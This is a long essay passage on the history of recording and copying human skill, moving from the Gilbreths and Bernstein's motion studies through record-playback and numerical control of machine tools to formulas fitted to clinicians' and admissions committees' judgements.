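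The technique outlasted the Gilbreths' contracts. In 1923 Kodak brought out cheaper cameras with a spring drive steady enough to make the separate clock unnecessary. Lillian trained engineers from firms such as General Electric and Macy's, made peace with the Taylor Society, and in 1930 won generous praise from Hathaway. According to Price's *One best way*, scientific management had absorbed the Gilbreths' innovations by the start of the Second World War. Engineers evidently found film useful for redesigning jobs, but the Gilbreths' claim that a person could acquire a skill from a record of somebody else's movements remained largely untested.

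### What Bernstein measured

The Gilbreths saw differences between workers mainly as a problem to remove. Nikolai Bernstein, a young Soviet doctor, eventually concluded instead that some variation is part of how the body achieves a steady result. He started at the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow, where, according to Betz's *Nikolai A. Bernstein* (2021), he first studied the hammer strokes of metalworkers.

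Bernstein's method was similar to the timed light trace. He photographed the moving arm at equal intervals, plotted the position of each joint and calculated its speed and the forces acting on it, which could take months. *Forward to Bernstein* (Biryukova and Sirotkina, 2020) describes his 1923 study of hammering, in which he compared two ways of swinging a hammer. In one, the worker lifted his upper arm out to the side, and in the other, he kept the whole arm in a vertical plane. Bernstein judged them by the hammerhead's speed at the end of the stroke.

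The sideways stroke was better than the vertical one because the joints moved less, the hammerhead travelled further, and the hammer didn't waste energy by recoiling. Bernstein also found an anatomical reason. The sideways stroke moves the arm in the direction that the deltoid, the strongest shoulder muscle, pulls it, while the vertical stroke follows the pull of one of the weakest.

So far this is close to a search for the one best way. Bernstein's 1924 papers, as listed in *Biomechanical Analysis of Tool Use*, are titled "Normalization of movements", and one is on chiselling.

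A popular version of the hammering study seems to attribute a later idea to an early experiment. In that version, Bernstein found that a skilled worker's joints moved differently on every strike while the hammer kept to nearly the same path, and he called this "repetition without repetition". But Biryukova and Sirotkina's account of the study doesn't compare one strike with the next, and Meijer and Wagenaar (1998), in *Bernstein's Rejection of Braune and Fischer*, say that Bernstein was struck by how regular the movements were in his first results. The original paper is about seventy pages long, so it may contain a measurement that these summaries omit.

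Meijer and Wagenaar trace how Bernstein's view changed. In the early 1920s he accepted that one could infer the forces that caused a filmed movement, and then infer the nerve signals from those forces. By 1929 he was emphasising that different combinations of forces can produce the same movement. In 1935 he also rejected the inference from forces to nerve signals, because the same signal can produce different forces. He proposed that the overall shape of a movement stays the same across repetitions while its small details vary.

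He did have measurements of this kind by 1936, but of walking. In his paper of that year, which Meijer and Wagenaar introduce in translation, he reports that a healthy person's steps follow very similar paths, while the forces that produce them vary much more. In patients with tabes dorsalis, a disease that damages the sense of where one's limbs are, he reports that the paths vary more than the forces. This would be expected if healthy people use that sense to keep adjusting their forces to produce the right path. Meijer and Wagenaar warn that his wider scheme for classifying movement disorders was based more on enthusiasm than on data.

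The phrase "repetition without repetition" has also shifted in meaning. According to *Repetition without Repetition* (2011), an introduction to Bernstein for musicians, he used it to describe training. A learner repeats the task, but the movement changes as he improves, and later he practises it in varied conditions so that he can cope with surprises. *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* uses the phrase more broadly, to mean that repeated attempts at one task involve different movements of the joints and muscles. That is a reasonable extension, since Bernstein wrote in his last years that no two steps are identical, even on a straight path. *Performing is adapting*, a 2026 paper on handball, goes further and attributes to Bernstein the "central insight" that having more joints than a task needs is a resource and not a problem. But Bernstein himself had formulated it as the problem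 of redundancy. Biryukova and Sirotkina credit two later researchers, Gelfand and Latash, with proposing in 1998 to call it "abundance" instead.

Bernstein and his colleague Popova recorded fourteen virtuoso pianists playing repeated octaves. To play louder, the pianists made the same type of movement with more force, but when they played faster, the movement itself changed. At a slow tempo they made separate strokes with pauses between them. At the fastest tempo, the wrist muscles only held steady while the forearm swung the hand. The Gilbreths were right that a fast movement isn't a slow one sped up, so a recording of an expert who slows down to demonstrate may show a different skill.

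### Finding a goal in the variation

The later idea suggests a way to infer what a person is trying to do: record many repetitions and look for what stays constant. Take an invented example, in which the angle of a hammer when it lands is the sum of the worker's shoulder angle and elbow angle. Over many strikes, each joint misses its average with a variance of 4, or typically by about two degrees. If the two errors had nothing to do with each other, the variance of the landing angle would be 4 + 4 = 8. But suppose that when the shoulder goes too far, the elbow nearly always makes up for it, so that the covariance of the errors is −3.9. Then

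Var(shoulder + elbow) = 4 + 4 + 2 × (−3.9) = 0.2

and the landing angle typically varies by less than half a degree. The difference between the two joint angles has a variance of 4 + 4 + 7.8 = 15.8. The worker hardly lets the sum change but lets the difference wander, which suggests that he is aiming for a particular landing angle and doesn't mind how the joints share the work.

A single recording could not have shown this. If it shows the shoulder at 32 degrees and the elbow at 58, the worker may have wanted a total of 90, or he may equally have wanted his shoulder at 32. Even with a thousand recordings, a machine that learned each joint's average and spread separately would miss the connection between the joints. Its landing angle would have a variance of 8, forty times the worker's, even though each joint taken alone would vary just as the worker's did.

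Changing conditions can reveal a goal in the same way. *Repetition without Repetition* describes a concert at which Itzhak Perlman played the Dvořák violin concerto, apparently in perfect tune. When he began to retune before the encore, his violin was so far out of tune that the audience laughed. He must have been putting his fingers in different places from usual, so he was aiming at the pitch and not at a position on the fingerboard. The reasoning is sound, though the evidence is an anecdote that relies on one listener's ear.

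Modern studies of stone knappers, who shape stones by striking them, come closer to testing the popular version of the hammering story. *Tool use ability depends on understanding of functional dynamics and not specific joint contribution profiles* describes a study in which knappers coordinated their arms to keep the working point of the hammerstone steady. Novices kept it less steady than experts did, possibly because they misjudged how hard to strike rather than because they coordinated their joints badly.

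Biryukova and Sirotkina describe another study, in which researchers tracked seven joint angles in knappers at four levels of skill. The best experts used the widest variety of joint movements and the weakest learners the narrowest. But the best experts also had the least joint variation that left the hammer's position and angle unchanged. This complicates the invented example, in which most of the variation cancels out, because nearly everything these experts' joints did helped to move the hammer. An analyst who assumed that skill always shows up as large errors cancelling each other would have misjudged them.

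A quantity may also stay constant without being anyone's goal. Beginners at pistol shooting tend to lock the elbow and wrist, so those angles hardly vary, but their goal is to hit the target. A better test is to disturb the movement, perhaps by nudging the arm or swapping the hammer for a heavier one, and see what the person corrects. The analyst also has to measure the right quantity. Bernstein needed a good deal of extra information about the body to calculate forces from his photographs, and first-person video for training robots doesn't measure grip directly either. And a firm that succeeded in drilling everyone in one best way would have removed much of the variation that could show which parts of the method mattered.

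Within these limits, the method can identify the immediate goal of an act, such as landing a hammer squarely. It reveals almost nothing about the worker's purpose, since the hammer lands at the same angle whether he works for wages or for pleasure. It also doesn't reveal what the person who set the task wants from the work.

On the easy jobs in Roy's machine shop, the operators turned in close to $10 a day although the jobs and piece prices kept changing, so an analyst with enough of those records could have worked out that $10 was a target. The records would not have shown why the men had chosen it, or that the managers wanted them to produce more.

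## 1946–1970s: Recording a machinist's movements on tape

The Gilbreths' films and wire models could only help another person learn a movement. In 1947 engineers at General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a lathe that could repeat a movement from a recording. Someone made the first part by operating the lathe by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions. The lathe then made copies by playing back the tape. General Electric called this *record-playback*.

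Several inventors had the idea at about the same time. In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, the historian of technology David Noble (2011) traces the method's name to a 1945 patent application by Leif Eric de Neergaard, who later built a version for the Gisholt Machine Tool Company in Wisconsin. In Canada, Eric Leaver and George Mounce had a lathe running from a recording in 1947. Noble interviewed many of the American engineers about thirty years later, and much of the story depends on what they remembered.

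### What the tape stored

General Electric's engineers geared a small rotary generator to each moving part of the machine. Every 0.075 inches of movement turned the generator once and shifted its signal by a full cycle, or 360 degrees, against a steady reference signal. The tape held one such signal for each direction of movement, along with the reference. The system was accurate to about a thousandth of an inch, or a shift of 360 × 0.001 / 0.075 = 4.8 degrees.

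During playback, the controls compared the signal on the tape with the live signal from the generator, and a motor moved the part until the two matched. The tape could also switch equipment such as the coolant pump on and off.

Leaver and Mounce's patent, *Method and apparatus for the automatic control of machinery* (1949), lists much the same contents: the position, direction and speed of each controlled part. The inventors wanted to automate anything a person could do with the machine by hand. They also proposed recording slowly and playing back faster.

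Speeding up the recording would save time if the machinist had slowed down only to be careful, but he might have slowed down because the tool was chattering or the metal was hard. The tape did not record his reason, so anyone who sped it up had to know which slow passages the job needed.

The General Electric engineers also planned to cut out "dead time", when the machinist stopped to measure the part or look at the blueprint. A machinist measures to find out whether he needs another cut and how deep it should be, but these pauses look like waste on the tape because no part of the machine moves.

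Lawrence Peaslee, one of the system's designers, thought the tape would capture even unconscious skill, such as the small adjustments a machinist makes as his tool wears down. It would, but replaying those adjustments could cause errors. Suppose a machinist's tool has worn by two thousandths of an inch, so he moves it that much closer to the metal and the part comes out right. If the shop plays the tape back with a fresh tool, the machine makes the same extra movement and cuts two thousandths too deep.

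The system corrected errors only in the machine's position, and it had no instrument for measuring the part. A harder casting would therefore get the same cut at the same speed, although Taylor's experiments had shown how much the right speed depends on the metal. In Bernstein's terms, the machinist kept the result the same by varying his movements, which playback could not do.

Noble writes that the recorded motions embodied the machinist's "intelligence, skill, tacit knowledge, and judgment", but it would be more accurate to say they embodied his decisions about one piece of metal on one day. Noble himself lists things that could spoil a replay, including temperature, tool wear and irregular workpieces, and says most of the designers underestimated them. These designers expected unskilled operators to do little more than load and unload the machine.

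The demonstrations could not show how much of a first-rate machinist's skill the tape would capture, because the engineers did all the machining themselves. General Electric employed some of the most skilled machinists in the world, but the Schenectady works had just been through a bitter strike, and the engineers did not tell the union about the project. Rudy Hertz, the best-known demonstrator in the history of record-playback, is a fictional machinist in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952). Vonnegut, then a publicist for General Electric, based the novel partly on the system. In it, three young engineers record Hertz, who doesn't quite understand what the instruments are for but is proud that they chose him.

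### Starting from the drawing instead

The rival method, *numerical control*, did not need a machinist to make the first part. It started from the drawing. George Reynolds, an engineering student, set out the steps in a prize-winning paper, and Reynolds (1958), in *Computer Control of Machine Tools*, gives roughly this sequence:

1. A planner finds every point on the drawing where one line or curve changes into another, and writes down its coordinates.
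2. He lists the points in the order in which the tool will reach them, with a speed and feed for each stretch.
3. A typist punches the list onto paper tape.
4. A computer calculates the path of the centre of the cutting tool and punches it onto a second tape.
5. A control unit reads the second tape and drives the motors, while sensors measure how far each part of the machine has moved.

The fourth step is necessary because a cutter has width. When a cutter half an inch across cuts the outside of a disc with a radius of 2 inches, its centre must follow a circle with a radius of 2.25 inches. On a wing panel that curves in three dimensions, the same correction takes a lot of arithmetic.

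The drawing specified the shape, so with this method nobody had to infer the immediate goal from a machinist's movements. *Scientific American*, quoted in Make's *Punch Tape Programmable Metal Mill from 1952*, called the 1952 machine's punched tape the "model" of the object to be made. But a drawing does not specify how to hold the metal, which cut to make first or how fast to go. Machinists had often made these choices at the machine, and now a planner had to make them in advance.

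The idea came from John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who was already using a computer to calculate the points on a difficult curve. The Air Force gave him a contract in 1949, and he passed most of the research to the Servomechanisms Laboratory at MIT, which had experience with controls for guns. In September 1952 the laboratory demonstrated a milling machine that could move its tool along three axes at once.

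The MIT engineers expected preparing the tapes to be the easy part. In his essay *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) says that few of them had any machining experience, but they had "sufficient hubris" to think they could easily synthesize a machinist's skill. Graduate students prepared the first tapes by hand, and a complex part could take weeks. Douglas Ross, the mathematician who took over the programming work, later admitted that his group "knew nothing about programming parts".

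In 1955 the laboratory received the first economic study of numerical control. Two economists had asked New England machine shops what they would charge for a set of sample parts, then compared those prices with the laboratory's own costs. A senior member of the laboratory noticed that numerical control was more expensive for the vast majority of the parts, and wondered how to write the report without leading readers to the obvious conclusion. The published version called numerical control "competitive" but conceded that it was not an unqualified success, mainly because of the cost of programming.

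Ross's answer was a programming language called APT (Automatically Programmed Tools). Earlier programs had a separate routine for each type of shape, whereas APT had one general method for moving a tool through space. A programmer described the part's surfaces and the motion he wanted, and the computer calculated the detailed instructions. APT could handle up to five axes, so the tool could tilt as well as move.

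The Air Force wanted a common language so that factories could exchange programs quickly in an emergency, and APT became the industry's standard. It was a heavy burden for small shops because it needed a large computer, and its early programmers were all professional mathematicians. Ross himself called it "erratic and unreliable" for a long time. MIT had set out to do without the machinist's skill, but at first its system required skills that were scarcer and more expensive.

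Few companies would have paid for this themselves. From 1955 the Air Force ordered 105 numerically controlled machines, installed them in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Noble puts military spending on the technology between 1949 and 1959 at $62 million or more, and attributes the figure to Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the control systems the Air Force bought.

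### "What we say, not what we do"

General Electric sold only one full record-playback system, to the machine-tool maker Giddings and Lewis, and had moved on to numerical control by the mid-1950s. Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor. Whoever made the first part on a record-playback machine set the speeds and the number of cuts, while a programmer in an office set them for numerical control. Noble reports that one visitor to a General Electric demonstration asked for a machine that would do "what we say, not what we do".

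In the version of the remark in Noble's book, an engineer from a leading machine-tool company says, "I want the machine to do what I tell it, not what I do." Noble hears two complaints in this: that a tape could never do better than the person who made it, and that managers would still depend on workers to carry out their instructions. The first fits the words better, since the engineer says "I" for both the telling and the doing. However, the people who repeated the remark to Noble were recalling it decades later.

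Other interviews support Noble more directly. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at General Electric, told him that record-playback left the machinist in control of "feeds, speeds, number of cuts, output", and that numerical control gave this control to management. "Why shouldn't we have control over it?" Troup asked. John Dutcher, a consulting engineer at General Electric, remembered Bethlehem Steel asking for an automatic grinding machine because its operators would finish only so many steel rolls a day, whatever the managers wanted. Taylor had fought this kind of output restriction at Midvale. A recording made by the same operators could have preserved the pace they chose.

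There were also reasonable technical arguments against record-playback. The Air Force wanted parts that needed four or five axes of movement, which a machinist could not coordinate by hand. Making a tape tied up a production machine. Recording introduced small errors, and playback added more. For complicated curves, the machinist usually had to guide the tool with a stylus that followed a template, and somebody had to make the template first. Numerical control was expected to save much of the cost of templates and other special tooling.

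Noble replies that more than 90% of metalworking jobs were within a machinist's abilities. Even the five-axis argument was inconclusive. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a five-axis machine to mill aircraft skins, and Giddings and Lewis won the contract with a proposal to record the movements from a template. But the company switched to computed tapes before regular production began, so nobody found out how well the recordings would have worked. The machine still ran from magnetic tape, but the signals on it came from a computer instead of a recording.

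The subsidy is a bigger problem for Noble's argument. If managers had wanted control of the shop floor badly enough, they should have been willing to pay for numerical control. But Noble writes in his essay that until 1953 only one company, Giddings and Lewis, was interested enough to invest its own money in it, and in his book he traces at least some of that firm's spending back to the Air Force. Record-playback had no customer comparable to the Air Force. General Electric also marketed it only to machine tool makers, so the small shops that might have wanted it may never have heard of it.

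Historians disagreed about how far Noble had proved his case. *Technology and Culture*'s obituary, *David F. Noble* (2011), describes a "stinging" review in *Science* by the labour historian David Brody. Brody shared Noble's interest in workers' control but thought Noble's dogmatism harmed the thesis. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but objected that Noble neglected economic explanations in favour of social and political ones.

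Noble's best evidence on the economic point comes from the Ford Motor Company, about twenty years after the General Electric demonstrations. Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's tool and die shop at Dearborn, thought the company's computer-based method of programming numerically controlled machines was needlessly complicated. He spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simpler method, and they prepared tapes for three typical parts at a fifth of the cost and in a quarter of the time. Machinists programmed all of the shop's straight-cut milling this way for a year and a half. Then the union demanded that its members keep the programming work, and Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to return to the expensive method.

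In 1972 Kuhn tried something closer to record-playback. He traced a cast of a car part with a probe that recorded the path for the cutter, and had a tape for a window regulator ready in ten minutes. Ford, whose usual method could take days, dropped this approach too.

These are Kuhn's accounts, and he was still angry about the decisions. If they are right, Ford was willing to pay a good deal to keep programming away from the union. That makes Noble's explanation of the earlier choice more plausible, but it does not show that control over workers was decisive in the 1950s. The Air Force's money would probably have been enough to establish numerical control even if managers had trusted their machinists completely.

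### Who controlled the machines in practice

Managers who bought numerical control to get rid of skilled operators were often disappointed. Castings varied, tools wore down and programs contained mistakes. One operator, Roger Tulin, described castings that bent slightly when he clamped them and sprang back afterwards, so that a flat cut came out curved. Neither the drawing nor a recording would have contained information about such problems. Noble reports that many firms first put unskilled people on the machines, then realized their mistake and upgraded the job.

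Operators had to be able to intervene, so the machines had dials for overriding the programmed feed rate. Workers also used the dials to control their pace, and in some shops all the dials were set to 70% or 80%. Managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%. Some managers locked the dials, but then the operators could not make the corrections that kept the parts usable.

B. Kuttner, who ran a company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, raised a different objection in a December 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, where the journalist James Fallows had reviewed Noble's book. Kuttner wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make small batches to order, and that most of these shops had fewer than fifty employees. He said they liked the machines because switching between batches was easy. He had never seen a shop adopt them successfully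 without putting an experienced machinist in charge, and that machinist now planned the cuts as well as making them. Kuttner called this the opposite of deskilling.

Fallows replied with figures from a 1983 *American Machinist* survey. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment, so small shops could not have had close to 90% of it. He also pointed out that a job shop can be a department of a large factory. But the smallest firms' share was growing as prices fell, and Fallows thought Kuttner's description might become more typical. He found Noble's history of how the machines came about much more persuasive than Noble's suggestion that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

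Kuttner's shops are weak evidence about what managers wanted in the 1950s, because the machines had become much cheaper since then, but they do suggest that numerical control did not have to separate planning from doing. Noble's own essay supports this with two factories that used similar computerized machines in the 1970s. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could change a program. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, where the union was strong, the operators routinely corrected the programs. When an operator was satisfied, he pressed a button to produce a new tape, which the factory kept for future use once a programmer had approved it.

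The Kongsberg tapes therefore contained skilled operators' corrections to instructions that did not quite work, which neither a drawing nor a recording of one successful part would have included. The operators had to be willing to save their improvements. They had far less reason to withhold them than the men in Roy's machine shop, because their union had won a say in how the factory used its computers.

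### Robots led by hand

Record-playback did succeed in robotics. George Devol, a self-taught inventor, built a lathe that recorded its own motions, then applied the same principle to a mechanical arm. According to Noble, Devol and the engineer Joseph Engelberger produced their first robot, the Unimate, in 1958 and sold one to General Motors three years later. To program it for a job such as spot welding or spray-painting, a worker led the arm through the motion by hand, and the robot recorded and repeated it.

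Some managers feared that workers would teach the robots to work slowly, as they might have feared with the lathe. But Engelberger thought workers would get the best out of the machines. His staff taught workers to program the robots and urged engineers to keep away, because engineers might make the robots more sophisticated and less practical.

Noble attributes the success to the difficulty of describing a robot's surroundings mathematically. The arm has to reach around objects in a crowded space. In 1959 Engelberger found that computing its movements from numbers would be too difficult and expensive, and leading the arm by hand avoided the calculation.

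Spray-painting also suited recording because a painter's skill lies largely in the gun's path, speed, angle and distance from the surface, all of which a recording of motion can store. The gun doesn't touch the work, so the robot doesn't have to sense how hard to press. A stroke that is slightly off will usually still leave an acceptable coat, whereas a machined part may be scrap if it is a few thousandths of an inch out. There was also more to gain from copying a painter than a machinist, because the machinist's part was already on a blueprint, while a drawing of a car door doesn't show the strokes that will cover it evenly.

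Repeating the movements repeats the result only if the factory also keeps everything else the same, such as the position of each door and the thickness of the paint. A painter who saw a door hanging crooked would adjust his movements, but a robot that only replayed his recorded strokes would spray where the door should have been.

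## 1954–1980s: Formulas fitted to experts' past decisions

A recording of a spray-painter's strokes shows what he did but not what he saw. From the 1950s, psychologists studying judgement recorded both. For each case, they wrote down the facts in front of the expert, known as *cues*, and the expert's decision. Then they fitted a formula that calculates the decision from the cues. The expert didn't have to explain anything, unlike those whom engineers later interviewed for rules, and the formula also gave answers for new cases. Some of these psychologists called the formula the expert's "policy", much as AI developers use the word today.

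*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) credits the idea to Henry Wallace, later vice president under Franklin Roosevelt. In 1923, Wallace suggested using such formulas to work out what was on a corn judge's mind.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experienced clinicians with formulas at predicting outcomes such as patients' response to treatment. Researchers had fitted these formulas to the known outcomes of past cases, not to the clinicians' judgments, by calculating which weights on the cues would have predicted those outcomes best. In one of the studies, a clerk made predictions about 162 college freshmen by putting two numbers for each student into an equation.

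Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and the formula won or tied in all of them. Psychologists had expected formulas to set a floor that clinicians would exceed, but Dawes (1972) writes in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that "the floor was a ceiling". A later preface to Meehl's book, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

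Fitting this kind of formula requires known outcomes, which are often unavailable. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. He only occasionally learns what happened to them. A researcher could still fit a formula to the psychologist's own judgements and use it in his place, though one might expect the formula to be no more accurate than he is.

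Lewis Goldberg tested this with data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had all rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. They saw only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire called the MMPI. The patients' existing diagnoses served as the outcome measure.

For each clinician, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared the clinician and the formula with the diagnoses, using correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The typical clinician's correlation was .28 and the typical formula's was .31. The difference is small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the clinicians they came from, and none did much worse. When he fitted the weights to a seventh of the profiles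 and tested them on the rest, the formula still did better than the clinician 79% of the time.

The result was surprising because clinicians believed they were reading patterns, in which the meaning of one score depended on the others. A formula that only multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results can't represent such patterns.

### Why the copy can beat the expert

Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". He gets bored, tired or ill, and rates the same profile differently on different occasions. These fluctuations can only make him less accurate, and the formula doesn't have them. (Programs trained on pilots' recorded flights later turned out to be steadier than the pilots.)

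The *lens model equation* makes this argument exact. Its name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as seeing the world through cues, as if through a lens. It uses two linear formulas based on the same cues, one fitted to the expert's judgements and the other to the outcomes:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **r** is the expert's accuracy, or the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
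- **G** is the agreement between the two formulas, or the correlation between their predictions.
- **Re** is the predictability of the outcome, or how closely the formula fitted to the outcomes matches them.
- **Rs** is the consistency of the expert, or how closely the formula fitted to the judgements matches them.
- **C** is the expert's unmodelled skill. It is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and it is positive if the expert tends to depart from his own formula in the right direction.

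If G is .9, Re is .6, Rs is .7 and the expert has no unmodelled skill (C = 0), his accuracy is .9 × .6 × .7 = .378. The formula fitted to his judgements is perfectly consistent, so its Rs is 1 and its accuracy is G × Re = .9 × .6 = .54. For the expert to match it, C would have to be about .28.

For Goldberg's clinicians, G averaged .68, Re .46 and Rs .77, so the first part of the equation gives about .24. Their actual accuracy was .28, because C averaged .08. They evidently saw something in the profiles that a linear formula missed, but they lost slightly more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from this extra insight.

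Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also removes much of the noise. The averaged ratings scored .35, and a formula fitted to them did no better, at .33. We would expect this if the formulas had outperformed individual clinicians by being more consistent.

But if a clinician gives one score too much weight on every profile, a formula fitted to their decisions will too. In the invented example, the best linear formula would reach .6, but the copy reaches only .54 because it keeps the expert's mistaken weights. Averaging many experts doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Goldberg quotes a warning to this effect from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing.

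"Consistency" is also a slightly misleading name for Rs. An expert who applied a complicated rule the same way every time would score low if a linear formula could not reproduce it. The method treats whatever the formula can't fit as noise, and researchers can use C to check whether that was a mistake only if they know the outcomes.

### Graduate admissions and random weights

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tried the method on his department's admissions committee. The committee had each applicant's undergraduate grades, scores on a standard entrance test, and a rough measure of the quality of their college. In 1969 the faculty rated 111 students the committee had admitted between 1964 and 1967. The committee's original judgements correlated .19 with these ratings, and the predictions of a formula fitted to those judgements correlated .25. The .19 is a rough figure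 because the committee had kept changing its rating scale, so Dawes could use only 23 of the students to measure its accuracy.

In *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), Dawes argued that the committee didn't know what qualities it might be looking for beyond grades and test scores, "except perhaps on a vague verbal level", and had no way of assessing them. Two of the ordinary cues, each alone, predicted the ratings better than the committee did, so trying to judge other qualities seemed to make the committee's decisions worse. Experts who can't say what they are looking for may or may not have tacit skill, and only an outcome measure can settle which.

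At first Dawes, much like Goldberg, argued that the formula extracted the sound principles that an expert followed imperfectly. In 1972 he wrote, "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build formulas with random weights, 10,000 for each task. The assistant put the cues on a common scale and made sure each one counted in the right direction, so that higher grades, for example, always helped an applicant. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. The figures below are correlations with the outcome.

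| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year graduate grades (judged by Illinois students) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades (judged by Oregon students) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
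| Faculty ratings (Oregon admissions committee) | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the copied weights on the first two tasks, better on the next two and worse on the last. Giving every cue the same weight worked better than the copied weights on all five.

This works because different weights often lead to nearly the same ranking. Suppose one committee counts grades twice as much as test scores, and another does the opposite. If grades and test scores are uncorrelated, the two committees' totals still correlate at .80. If grades and test scores correlate at .5, the totals correlate at about .93.

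So a formula may predict a committee's decisions well and still be a poor guide to what the committee values. Dawes called linear formulas "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit the data too easily. The identifiability problem is milder here than with Taylor's paired timings, where no amount of data could have resolved it. An analyst could tell the two committees apart with enough decisions, especially about applicants with high grades and low scores or the reverse. But the analyst probably couldn't do so with a hundred ordinary applications and an inconsistent committee.

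The random formulas still needed people to choose the cues and to know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes thought expertise lay in these judgments, and his best evidence is Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded a set of features for each and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. The formula replaced only the doctors' final step, and someone who could read a biopsy still had to supply the features. Biederman and Shiffrar went further with chick sexing, because their instruction sheet taught novices to see the feature itself.

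When people disagree about what they want, their past decisions may be a poor guide. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the existing one and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it. A formula fitted to the police department's earlier choices would have left out what the objectors wanted.

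### How large the advantage is

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 tasks, many of them laboratory exercises. People's judgements had an average accuracy of .55, compared with an estimated .64 for formulas fitted to those judgements. The formulas' advantage was smaller when the judges had more expertise.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 52 tasks and excluded studies in which the judges learned how accurate they had been. The formula did better than the judges on 42 of the tasks, by an average of .07. It beat novices by .12 but experts by only .03, with an uncertainty range of −.07 to .10 for experts. It is therefore safer to say that the formula usually does about as well as the expert it is based on, which is still impressive for a formula that only multiplies and adds.

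Whether an expert or the formula fitted to their decisions predicts better can also depend on how the data are prepared. In one study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the formulas fitted to their predictions were right 72% of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after adjusting some financial ratios with very skewed distributions, and 72% of the formulas then beat their officers. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

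### What the formulas left out

In most of these studies, the expert and the formula had the same written information. A clinician who meets a patient also notices things that nobody has recorded, and Dawes acknowledged that the studies excluded these. The studies therefore can't show that a formula would beat a clinician who meets the patient. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges' unmodelled skill averaged .13 when the judges had to find the cues themselves, compared with .03 when researchers supplied them. They took this as a sign that the judges were using information the researchers had not recorded.

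A formula also can't account well for a fact that is decisive but rare. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, when he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which has no weight for broken legs because they hardly ever occur in the data.

But experts tend to see too many exceptions like the broken leg. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for the MMPI because it made "obvious errors", although no one had found a clinician who did better. Dawes also pointed out that when a committee makes an exception for a talented applicant with a low score, it has to turn away someone with a higher score, and it might have found that person just as talented if it had looked.

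The most serious gap in the data is that the Oregon faculty could rate only students whom the committee had admitted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole decisions in Pennsylvania, which have the same gap. A parole board can find out whether a released prisoner commits another crime, but not whether a prisoner it kept in would have. Chick sexers who disagreed about a bird could cut it open to check, but an admissions committee has no equivalent check for a rejected applicant.

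Missing outcomes also distort the cases that remain. Suppose a committee marks grades and test scores out of ten and admits everyone with a total of at least 14. A student admitted with 5 for grades must have scored 9 or 10 on the test. So among admitted students, weak grades go with strong test scores, and grades can look almost useless as a predictor even if they matter a lot. Applicants with 5 for both would show how much grades matter, but the committee rejected them, so their outcomes are unknown.

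Experts can even make their own predictions come true. Dawes borrows the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from a table, gives it less attention and gets a poor tip, which the waiter's records would show as a correct prediction.

### What the method needed

Goldberg's task suited the method well because every clinician saw the same 11 numbers for every patient. Nobody had to decide afterwards what counted as a cue, as someone would with a film of a person packing aprons.

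There were also plenty of similar cases to fit the formulas to. For the 200 profiles from one of the seven sources, all 29 formulas beat their clinicians when Goldberg used every profile to fit the weights. When he used only 33 profiles and tested the formulas on the rest, they beat the clinicians just 62% of the time.

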